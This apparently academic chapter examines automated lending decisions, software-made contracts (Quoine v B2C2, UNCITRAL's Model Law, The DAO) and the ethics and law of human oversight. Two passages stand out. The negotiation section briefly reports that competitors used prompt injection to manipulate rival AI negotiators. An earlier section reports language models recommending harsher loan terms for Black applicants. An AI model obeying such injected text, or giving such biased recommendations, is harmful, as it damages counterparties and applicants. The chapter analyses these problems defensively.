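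Even a fair model can widen a gap in approval rates between groups if officers follow its advice selectively. Ge and colleagues set out the mathematics, which a small example illustrates. Suppose officers working alone approve 60% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 50% in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. The table shows the gap after officers receive advice from each of two models that treat the groups equally.

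| Officers follow the model for | Gap if it approves 70% of both groups | Gap if it approves 55% of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 points | 10 points |
| Group A only | 20 points | 5 points |
| Group B only | 10 points, now in B's favour | 5 points |
| Everyone | None | None |

The more generous model can double the gap, while the stricter one can't widen it, however officers respond. This holds only if the model is never harsher than the officers towards group B or more generous than they are towards group A. But the stricter model turns away some creditworthy people in group A whom the officers would have approved. Ge and colleagues show that it can be impossible for a model to be fair by itself, safe against selective use and more accurate than the people it advises.

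Ge and colleagues describe research that found this danger in Virginia courts, where judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high risk scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence.

Language models may add their own bias. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reproduces the abstract of an experiment that varied the applicant's race on real loan applications. Several generations of models from three developers recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was largest for people with low credit scores. A simple instruction to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. Newer models may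 behave differently, but a loan officer would be unlikely to notice such a bias from individual files, because there is no otherwise identical applicant of another race to compare.

### When overruling the model helps

The meta-analysis *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses appeared mainly in tasks where people made decisions, as loan officers do. The combination tended to outperform people alone when they were already better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two.

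The lending studies are broadly consistent with this. BancaMia's committees improved with a score, but they were compared with people alone, which is an easier test than comparison with the model alone. The trade creditors faced something closer to the harder test and passed it only with customers about whom they probably had more information than the model used. Car-loan underwriters working alone did worse than software, so a lender in that position should expect free use of overrides to lower its profits. The average from other fields cannot show whether overrides would help a particular bank, because it mixes tasks in which people had private information with tasks in which they had exactly the same information as the AI.

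Overrides are most likely to help when the officer knows a relevant fact the model lacks and gains nothing personally from either decision. A phone call to the borrower's main customer can supply such a fact. Overrides are likely to do harm when officers reweigh figures the model has already used, or when a bonus, a sales target or a rival's offer favours approval. One officer can make both kinds of override in the same week, so a bank learns little from its overall override rate.

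A bank would learn more from overrides if officers recorded the specific fact behind each one and whether the model had access to it. Suppose that borrowers approved against the model's advice default 5% of the time when the officer cites a new document, and 15% of the time when the officer cites good character. If the bank accepts default rates of up to 8%, it should keep allowing the document-based overrides and restrict the others. It would have to pool results from many officers, because at an 8% default rate, an officer who makes 20 such loans a year will see only one or two defaults, too few to tell skill from luck. The records would show defaults only on loans that officers granted, so to judge their refusals, the bank would still have to lend to some of the people they turned away.

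## Contracts made and carried out by software

When two firms let their software deal with each other, a contract can bind both firms before anyone at either one knows it exists. By contrast, a loan officer who overrules a model has at least seen the application.

### How software makes and performs a contract

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. Suppose a packaging supplier's system offers boxes at £0.40 each and accepts any order for up to 20,000. A manufacturer's stock system orders 10,000 boxes whenever fewer than 2,000 are left, provided the price is no more than £0.45. When the stock falls to 1,900 one night, the manufacturer's system sends an order, the supplier's system confirms it, and the manufacturer owes £4,000. People at both firms chose the terms months earlier, but no person decided to make this particular purchase.

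Courts accepted contracts made by software long before AI agents existed. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on a 2007 English case about software for insurance brokers. A broker entered a customer's details, and the software calculated quotes and issued a policy under criteria the insurers had set. The English court held that the policy bound the insurer even while the insurer did not know about it.

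Software can also carry out a contract. A travel insurer might write code that looks up a flight's arrival time and pays the passenger £100 if the plane lands more than three hours late. Such code is often called a smart contract, especially if it runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. The passenger doesn't have to file a claim, and the insurer can't delay paying. But if the flight data wrongly show a whole day's flights as late, the code pays every insured passenger.

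### The trades of 19 April 2017

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market maker, a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell so that others can trade at any time. Quoine estimated that it did about 98% of the market making there. B2C2, an English company, was another market maker on the exchange. Its software traded around the clock, but its two founders monitored it only from 8 am to 6 pm, according to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019).

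One of the founders, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of the software. It based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange and could not run without any orders. Boonen therefore gave it a fallback price, in case there were too few, of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. He had first set the fallback at "a very high number", then lowered it to 50 and finally to 10.

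On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders. It sent no warning because its alerts were turned off. Over the next six days, customers used up most of the remaining orders.

Late on 19 April, the exchange's software used the few remaining orders to calculate that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

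One of the customers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange spent about 3,000 on its behalf because the software did not check whether customers could pay. A capital threshold of the kind American brokers must use would have blocked most of that spending.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms said filled orders were irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk notice it had posted on its website a month earlier, which said it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The judges held that Quoine had not given users enough notice of this clause to make it part of the contract.

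### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. Under this doctrine in Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows this. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Four of the five appeal judges therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the offer could be traced back to his choices. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority called this artificial, since the parties had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a chance to review a trade before it went through.

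The majority asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he had meant to profit from that mistake. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual markets. He thought trades at that price were unlikely and had not considered forced purchases by borrowers.

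The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would not fail, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The software on both sides had worked as designed. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. This left B2C2 to claim damages.

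Courts also consider what the programmer learns later, up to the moment the contract is formed. If Boonen had discovered on 18 April that the exchange was running out of orders, and had left his software on to profit, B2C2 could have lost. This rule closes a loophole, but it may also discourage monitoring, because a firm that watches its software closely may learn things that a court can hold against it. Ignorance doesn't fully protect a firm, since courts may also consider what it ought to have known, but they then require unconscionable conduct as well.

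The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He concluded that a reasonable trader who had known what was happening that night would have thought something had gone badly wrong. Boonen's email showed that he had thought so too. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He objected that under the majority's test a programmer would have to know in advance that every possible trade at the fallback price would be a mistake, which is almost impossible to prove.

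Mance's approach would still protect outsiders, because a court could refuse to undo the original trade if B2C2 had sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer. B2C2's software had in fact sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine cancelled the trades, though nobody argued that those sales should prevent the cancellation.

Mance's result seems fairer in this case, because no sane buyer pays 250 times the market price. His test would be harder to apply to a trade at twice the market price during a crash, when even an expert might not be able to tell an error from panic. The majority's rule avoids that problem but lets B2C2 keep a windfall. An exchange can avoid both problems by stating clearly in its contract that it will cancel any trade more than, say, 20% away from the price elsewhere. Mance accepted that parties could do this, but pointed out that the law gives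 relief for a mistake in many disputes that the parties could also have covered in their contract.

### When the software surprises its user

The majority's reasoning is harder to apply to AI agents because a language model can give different answers to the same request, and the people who built it usually don't know about the contract it makes. In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which was written with both AI agents and older systems in mind. The model law is a template that countries can enact, so it has no legal force by itself.

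Under article 5, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an action to a person. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. The commission's guide to the law (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors that may help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

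The traveller whose agent booked a flight to Luton instead of Heathrow would therefore normally count as having made the booking. Attribution doesn't settle who must bear the loss, because other rules, such as those on mistake, still apply. The traveller may also have a claim against the agent's developer, but the Model Law leaves that question to other law.

Article 8 covers unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

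- the person whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

Suppose a fault makes the packaging supplier's agent offer boxes at £0.04 instead of £0.40. The manufacturer should realise that this is a mistake, so it probably can't hold the supplier to that price. If the agent offers £0.36, the manufacturer has no reason to suspect an error and can rely on the offer. The airline could likewise rely on the Luton booking, because Luton is a common destination.

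Article 8 would have given Quoine's customers a better argument than they had in Singapore, because it requires neither a mistake about a term nor unconscionable conduct. They might still have lost, because they would have had to show that B2C2 could reasonably be expected to know they didn't expect such a price, even though nobody at B2C2 was watching at the time. The exchange's rule that filled orders were irreversible might also have counted as an agreement to exclude article 8.

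UNCITRAL made article 8 optional, so a country can adopt the rest of the Model Law without it. Some drafters thought a special rule was unnecessary, or worried that it would interfere with national contract law. UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to establish what a person knew or intended when software acted for them, for example from the way the software was designed, but left this to judges. Countries that adopt the Model Law could therefore still disagree about a case like Quoine's.

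Firms can agree on rules for automated contracting without waiting for their legislatures to act. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for businesses that contract through automated systems. The May 2026 draft was prepared for the European Law Institute, which had not yet approved it.

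Article 8 does not cover a person's own slip, such as typing the wrong number on a website. In the United States, section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, covers such errors. It applies to individuals dealing with another party's "electronic agent", a term that includes an ordinary web shop. The person can undo the transaction if the shop gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly after discovering it, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have benefited from it.

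Suppose a traveller types 11 tickets instead of 1. This rule lets the traveller cancel if the website charges the card immediately, but not if it first shows the number of tickets and the total and offers a way to change them. A seller can't remove the right to cancel in its terms and conditions, so the reliable way to avoid cancellations is to add a confirmation step. That step may prevent few errors, since people click through such screens, as the Citigroup trader in London did. The rule covers errors made by an individual, so it may not help a traveller whose AI agent orders the 11 tickets.

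### Reversing code that has already run

Quoine could cancel the trades within a day, rightly or wrongly, because it controlled the exchange's ledger. No single company has that power on a public blockchain. The case of The DAO, an investment fund launched on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016, shows what it takes to reverse transactions there.

The DAO was an investment fund with no managers. Investors sent it ether and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. Code held the money and let investors withdraw it, but the code sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. In June 2016 an attacker wrote a program that started another withdrawal each time ether arrived, before The DAO's code had updated the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, which was worth tens of millions of dollars.

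The attacker could not spend the money immediately, because The DAO's code held it in a separate account for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used this time to write a new version of the network's software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim refunds. This could work only if most of the people who ran the network's computers installed the new version, which they did in July.

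Others refused, arguing that the code had done exactly what it was written to do and that The DAO's own terms gave the code priority over any description of it. They also argued that if a majority could rewrite the ledger for a large and well-connected group of investors, it could do so for others, while someone who lost a small sum to a similar bug would get no help. They kept running the old version, on which the attacker still held the ether. That network still exists as Ethereum Classic.

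The objectors' first argument depends on the code being the whole agreement, which isn't always so. The Model Law allows contracts written in code, but UNCITRAL points out that code often only carries out terms set out elsewhere. In that case, a bug can make the software break the contract. The objection about unequal treatment is harder to answer, because it applies even if everyone agrees the code was wrong.

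The more certain a contract is to be carried out, the harder it is to correct a mistake. The passenger with a delayed flight benefits because the insurer can't hold back the £100, but the insurer also can't stop a payment based on bad data. A delay between the decision and the payment leaves some chance to correct a mistake. Suppose one automated payment in 1,000 is wrong, the average payment is £5,000, and a one-day delay allows a firm to stop half the wrong ones. If the firm could not otherwise recover the money, the delay saves an average of £2.50 per payment. At an interest rate of 8%, it costs the recipient about £1.10. A day's delay could cost a trader far more because prices move, so a price limit that blocks bad trades in advance makes more sense.

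### AI that reviews and negotiates contracts

AI tools also work on contracts that a person will sign. They can compare a supplier's draft with the firm's standard terms, propose changes or exchange offers with the other side. People usually still set the negotiating range, check important clauses and sign the contract.

The range of terms an agent may accept is a decision parameter. The manufacturer might let an agent agree to a price of £0.36 to £0.42 per box and a payment period of 30 to 60 days. But ranges that make sense separately can allow a bad combination. Paying £0.42 might be acceptable with 60 days to pay but not with 30. The manufacturer therefore needs to tell the agent how much a longer payment period is worth.

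In 2025 Vaccaro and colleagues reported on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators that then bargained with each other. Warm agents generally did better, while dominant ones were especially good at winning a larger share of the value. The style a firm chooses can therefore affect the price it gets. Some entrants also used prompt injection, putting text into a message to manipulate the other side's model. A firm should therefore enforce its limits with separate software that rejects any deal outside them, even if the agent has been persuaded to accept it.

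In February 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared legal AI tools with lawyers on contract review tasks. The tools were much faster, and the best of them extracted information from documents more accurately. The lawyers were better at redlining (marking changes to a contract), though newer models may have narrowed that gap.

A tool that is highly accurate on single clauses can still make an error in many of the contracts it reviews. If it assesses each clause correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 40 clauses of a contract right only about 45% of the time. At 99.5% accuracy, it does so about 82% of the time. Most of these errors will be harmless, so a lawyer with half an hour should start with the clauses that could cost the most, such as those on liability, price changes and termination, and then look for missing protections. This review should happen before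 anyone signs, because a signature normally binds the firm even if the signer has not read the contract.

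## The ethical case for keeping people involved

A firm can protect itself by involving a person in its decisions, as when it has a lawyer check a contract. It may also owe its customers that involvement, even if it doesn't make the firm's decisions more profitable.

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks the bakery's bank for £12,000 to buy a van. She earned £36,000 the year before last but only £24,000 last year, because she stopped work for four months to care for her dying father. She is now as busy as ever. The bank's model puts her risk of default at 11%. The bank declines anyone above 8%, so the software refuses her within seconds, and no employee sees the application.

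There are several moral arguments that a person should have been involved. Philosophers and lawyers developed most of them for courts, welfare offices and weapons, so they don't all apply fully to a bank. Unlike a defendant, who can't choose another court, the electrician can try another lender. That difference matters less if other lenders use the same credit file and similar models.

### Someone must be answerable

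The argument from responsibility has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, some person should have to answer for it.
2. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control.
3. Nobody controls the individual outputs of a model that learns from data.
4. Therefore, unless a person makes the decision, nobody is answerable for it.

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. To control an outcome, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. A programmer who writes every line of a program has that control, but one who trains a neural network doesn't, because nobody can read from its numerical weights what the network has learned. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important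 meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and nobody in the building chose it.

A bank has more control than the lift's manufacturer, because it can test a fixed version of its model before using it. It still can't foresee the electrician's refusal, but it may not need to in order to be responsible for it. The credit committee set the cut-off knowing that most of the people turned away would have repaid. Of 100 applicants with an 11% risk of default, about 89 would repay. The committee can answer for that policy. Matthias rejects such statistical answers, since a low error rate doesn't guarantee that a machine will be right in a given case. But a company that sells a drug knowing that one patient in a thousand will react badly has to answer for selling it, even if it can't predict which patient will.

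Matthias does not think a human reviewer would close the gap either. He points out that nobody would need software to diagnose lung cancer where no specialist is available if an expert could check every result. Banks, however, employ loan officers who could check refusals. If nobody checks them, someone at the bank chose that and should be able to justify it.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for people to remain responsible for what a machine does. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant the account to apply more widely.

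The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. A tester can find such a fault by changing the case and checking whether the output changes as it should. If the electrician had earned less because her customers had left, a refusal would be reasonable. A model that gives the same answer in that case and in her actual one is not tracking whether she can repay, which is what the bank cares about.

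The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A bank with capable staff can still fail this condition. Its data scientists may know that the model does badly on irregular incomes but consider lending policy the lending committee's responsibility, while the committee accepts that responsibility but believes the model handles such incomes well.

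A person who presses a button by reflex satisfies neither condition. Designers and policymakers can help to satisfy both, even if they never see the case. But meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good decisions. A lender that deliberately used its model to refuse everyone who had cared for a relative would still be fully in control of it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) identifies a danger in adding a person to an automated system so that somebody is answerable. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system, despite having had little control over it. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they relied on another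 reading, which was misleading. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters that started the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline mainly blamed human error.

The bank could create a moral crumple zone by giving an officer two minutes per refusal, a screen that shows only the score, and a "confirm" button. If the electrician complained, the bank would tell her that an experienced officer had reviewed her application, though the officer had no fair chance of learning about her father. Blame can also shift to the machine. According to an article on AIhub, attributing a failure to a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and chose to use it.

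Elish's point is an argument against holding people responsible for what they have no power over, and a bank can avoid this by matching each person's responsibility to their power. The officer can answer for reading the file, the committee for the cut-off, and the head of the modelling team for telling the committee where the model performs badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check in advance whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. A junior officer who can't open an applicant's bank statements may not feel free to object, so most of this duty falls on the bank.

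### Individual justice

Individual justice means judging each case on its own merits. The argument runs:

1. An applicant deserves a decision based on her own circumstances.
2. A model judges her by what happened to other people with similar data.
3. Only a person can recognise a circumstance that the data leave out and decide how much it should count.
4. Therefore, a person should judge her application.

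In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) cites Reuben Binns's view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes argues that predictive algorithms in courts conflict with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

An accurate model can still be unjust in this sense. Suppose it estimates an 11% risk for each of 100 self-employed applicants whose income fell by a third. Eighty lost customers and have a true risk of 13%. The other 20 took time off, have since gone back to work, and have a true risk of 3%. The average is 11%, so the estimate is accurate for the group as a whole. But the bank refuses 20 people whom it would have approved automatically if it had known why their income fell.

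The second premise exaggerates the difference between models and people. An officer who trusts the electrician because people who look after their parents tend to be reliable is also judging her by other people. The officer's real advantage is that they can ask for more facts and decide that a fact matters even if nobody listed it beforehand. If many applicants share a circumstance, the bank can add a question about it to the form and let the model use the answer, but no form can cover everything.

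The main objection is that discretion also lets in prejudice and inconsistency. One officer may accept the electrician's explanation and the next may not, and a confident applicant may do better than a shy one with identical accounts. Studies of lending have found that some officers' decisions reflect bias as well as useful knowledge. Green writes that officials who apply public policy to individuals have long faced a dilemma, because they must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's situation, and no balance between the two is objectively correct.

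One reply is that consistency is fair only when the cases are alike in the ways that matter. Refusing all 100 applicants is consistent, but it treats the 20 who kept their customers as if they had lost them. Allowing overrides only for documented facts reduces the room for prejudice but doesn't eliminate it, because an officer may demand proof from one applicant and take another's word. The bank therefore also needs to check whether officers demand proof from some groups of applicants more often than others.

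### Reasons and a hearing

Someone who faces a refusal may have a moral claim to challenge it, which lawyers call contestability. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a legal right of this kind in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). The moral argument goes roughly like this:

1. A lender should have good reasons for refusing someone.
2. The applicant often knows something that would show those reasons to be mistaken.
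3. She can use that knowledge only if the lender gives its reasons and considers her answer.
4. Therefore, the lender owes her an explanation and a hearing.

Kaminski and Urban argue that a right to contest a decision means little without an explanation. If the bank tells the electrician only that she "did not meet our lending criteria", she doesn't know what to dispute. But if it tells her that her income fell by a third and that the model treated the fall as lasting, she can send this year's invoices to show that the fall was temporary.

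Her complaint determines whether the hearing needs a person. If the software misread £24,000 as £2,400, it can correct the figure and run the model again. If she says the fall was temporary, software can handle this only if the bank has planned for such an explanation. If she objects that nobody should suffer for having cared for a dying parent, she is challenging the rule itself, and only someone with authority over the rule can properly answer her.

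Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no general justification for a right against the state to have a human make a decision. He points out that American courts promise only a process with an acceptable rate of error, not a correct decision, and that software often makes fewer errors than people on tasks both can do. He also doubts that people's interest in taking part in a decision requires a human to make it. Defendants usually take part in a trial through a lawyer, so the law there mostly protects their choice of representative. The word "dignity" needs a definition before it can support a right, and Huq cites a survey that found American Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses.

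Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A lending model is well calibrated if borrowers default as often as it predicts, which a bank can check through validation. If the bank's model overestimates how often self-employed borrowers default, the electrician has grounds for complaint before anyone reviews her application. But she would not have the default figures to prove it, so a regulator could enforce the right more easily.

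Calibration would not help her if she were one of the 100 applicants above, because the model's 11% was accurate for the group but not for her. Huq himself describes a case that shows why appeals matter. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious person looked into the result. Her case supports having a person available to review the software's decisions, but it does not show that a person must make every initial decision.

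Appeals also have a serious weakness. Green notes that they put the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. If a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 sound applicants, 5% of them appeal, and the appeals staff correct 60% of those cases, the process helps 30 of the 1,000. A bank can do better by explaining every refusal, making it easy to reply, and re-examining a random sample of refusals without waiting for complaints.

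### Preventing harm

A simpler argument is that lenders should take reasonable steps to avoid harming people, that models make harmful mistakes, and that human review prevents more harm than it causes. If all three premises are true, lenders should have people review their models' decisions.

Regulators often take the third premise for granted. In *AI in finance needs human oversight*, Nkhwashu (2025) reports that Nolwazi Hlophe, a financial technology specialist at South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority, said credit scoring was especially vulnerable to bias and human oversight was therefore crucial for trust. But reviewers also overlook errors and have biases, so the premise holds for only some reviews. An officer who saw only the electrician's income and score would probably refuse her too, while one who phoned her would hear about her father within minutes.

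The bank may still make too few of these calls, because it counts only its own gains. Suppose a call costs £20 and one call in 50 finds an applicant the model wrongly refused. The bank then spends £1,000 to find each one. If it earns £600 on the loan, it loses money on the calls. But if the applicant would lose £3,000 of work without the loan, the calls prevent more harm than they cost. A bank has a stronger duty to prevent a loss when its own mistaken assumption causes it, though it has no duty to prevent every loss its customers might suffer.

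### Consent and control over one's own money

People are entitled to decide what happens to their own money, and software that commits it without their agreement takes that decision away from them. It seems to follow that they should approve a transaction before the software carries it out.

This gives the electrician no claim to the £12,000 van loan, because the bank may decide how to lend its own money. But the argument does matter if she then asks an AI agent to find another lender and the agent accepts a five-year loan at 29% interest. With monthly repayments, she would pay almost £11,000 in interest. A loan officer who reviewed the agreement might protect her from a bad deal but could not consent for her.

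One objection to requiring human approval is that people can consent in advance. A borrower may have used an agent to avoid studying loan offers, and a compulsory approval screen would override that choice. Huq's observation about lawyers supports this objection, since choosing a representative is a way of exercising control.

Consent given in advance covers only what a person understood when giving it, and they must be able to withdraw it. If a business owner tells an automated system to pay her usual wholesaler up to £500 a month, she has consented to the payments that follow, and a limit is enough for routine payments like these. But an instruction to "get the best loan available" doesn't clearly cover a five-year loan at 29% interest, so she should approve a commitment of that size herself.

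### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms, of which 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means and the rest require human discretion or "meaningful" human involvement. Governments allow risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them, but most of the evidence suggests that people can't oversee them reliably. The condition therefore leaves much of the risk in place while reassuring the public. It also shifts blame from the officials who chose the algorithm to front-line staff.

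Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a risk score for offenders, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is useless if it may only support conclusions judges have already reached. A bank would take a similar position if it told investors that its model was better than its loan officers, then told the electrician that an officer had made the decision.

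He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. An agency could not use an untrustworthy algorithm even with a person in charge. The equivalent for a bank, before it refused anyone like the electrician, would be to show that its model works for irregular incomes and that its reviewers correct more decisions than they make worse.

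Green doesn't want to abandon human review, and he acknowledges evidence against his general claim. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. In the lending studies, people could also add value when they had information the model lacked. This suggests policymakers should ask under what conditions review works.

Another reply is that a mediocre reviewer may help the electrician now, while a better model could take a year to build. Green would probably answer that having the reviewer makes the bank less eager to build the better model. His remedy is also harder to apply to private firms, because although a regulator can examine a bank's evidence, a bank has no electorate to approve its algorithms. His criticism is most convincing against policies that require human review and nothing more, and much less so against a bank that measures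 what its reviewers catch and acts on the results.

### How review can harm applicants

Human review can cause delays, higher prices and refusals, which can harm applicants, as software errors can. A lender that adds reviews for its applicants' sake may therefore leave them worse off.

Suppose the bank does review the electrician's application and approves it after eight days. If she needed the van by Monday for a £4,000 job, the approval comes too late. Reviews also cost money. A £40 review equals 0.3% of a £12,000 loan but 4% of a £1,000 loan, so the burden is greatest for people who borrow small amounts. If the lender expected to earn only £30 on the smaller loan, the review turns it into a loss. The lender may then stop offering such loans, and the people who can't borrow as a result won't learn that a safeguard was the reason.

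Huq gives an example from outside finance. The city of Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents may have felt they had more control, but some households presumably waited longer for safe pipes.

The best reply to the argument for ending human reviews is that totals don't show who loses. Suppose that ending reviews saves 10,000 applicants £40 each (£400,000 in total) but costs 50 sound applicants £5,000 each (£250,000). A utilitarian, who adds up gains and losses, would end the reviews. A contractualist, who asks whether each person could reasonably accept a rule, might keep them, because each of the 50 can object to losing £5,000 so that others can save £40. The same people are also likely to lose repeatedly,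 since an income that one model classes as unusual will often be classed the same way by others.

A bank can avoid much of this conflict by approving clear cases automatically and using its reviewers for refusals where the applicant may have something to add. It still needs limits on automatic approvals, because a loan the electrician can't afford would harm her too.

### Before, during or after the decision

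Huq points out that people already shape nearly every algorithm by choosing its data and purpose. A right to a human decision is therefore a right to have a person exercise judgement later, after the software has classified the applicant. The moral arguments differ in how far they support that right.

| Argument | What would satisfy it in the electrician's case | Must a person act before the decision takes effect? |
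|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Named people who understand the model and answer for the cut-off | No |
| Individual justice | Someone who can hear why her income fell and change the outcome | Only if a later correction would come too late |
| Reasons and a hearing | A specific explanation and an appeal to someone with authority | No, if the appeal is quick |
| Prevention of harm | Whichever check prevents the most harm for its cost | Only where review works better than limits or an appeal |
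| Consent | Her own approval of a large, lasting commitment | Yes, but that person is the customer |

An appeal can address most of these arguments because a bank can usually reverse a refusal, whereas it may never recover a payment. But if the electrician's job starts on Monday, an appeal that takes three weeks will come too late. The bank would then have to decide appeals within a day or two, or have someone phone her before it refuses.

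## What the law counts as human involvement

The person handling a quick appeal, or a phone call before a refusal, may hear the applicant out or only click a button. Suppose a lender's clerk confirms 200 credit scores in a working day of seven and a half hours, which gives him 2 minutes and 15 seconds for each. His screen shows the score and a recommended decision. He can open the applicant's file but rarely does, and he needs a supervisor's permission to change a result. Last year he confirmed all but 50 of 44,000 recommendations.

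If the law treats these as human decisions, the lender may avoid duties that apply to automated ones. Most legal tests depend on what the clerk is able to do, and some are more detailed than others.

### What the person must be able to do

California has the most explicit definition. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making in July 2025, and firms must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The rules count a person as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The clerk fails the last requirement because he needs a supervisor's permission, and he probably fails the second because he seldom opens a file.

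In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means but doesn't define human involvement. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2017, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement", and the EU's AI Act lists abilities for people who oversee high-risk systems.

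| | Understand the output | Consider other information | Change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's rules | Know how to interpret and use it | Review everything relevant | Have authority to make or change the decision |
| EU guidelines on the GDPR | Be competent to assess it | Consider all the relevant data | Have authority to change the decision |
| British Act | Not spelled out | Not spelled out, but a firm must consider how far profiling produced the decision | Not spelled out |
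| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Interpret it correctly, know the system's limits and be aware of automation bias | Not spelled out | Be able to disregard, override or reverse it |

California's precise rules will help fewer borrowers than they might seem to, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers. The exemption covers most data about household loans. The rules may help business borrowers more, since the federal law applies to products for personal, family or household use.

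### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about an individual that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bakery run as a limited company has no rights under the article, but a self-employed electrician does.

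A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender relying on a contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The lender can therefore often refuse a loan without involving a person, as long as the applicant can ask for one to intervene afterwards.

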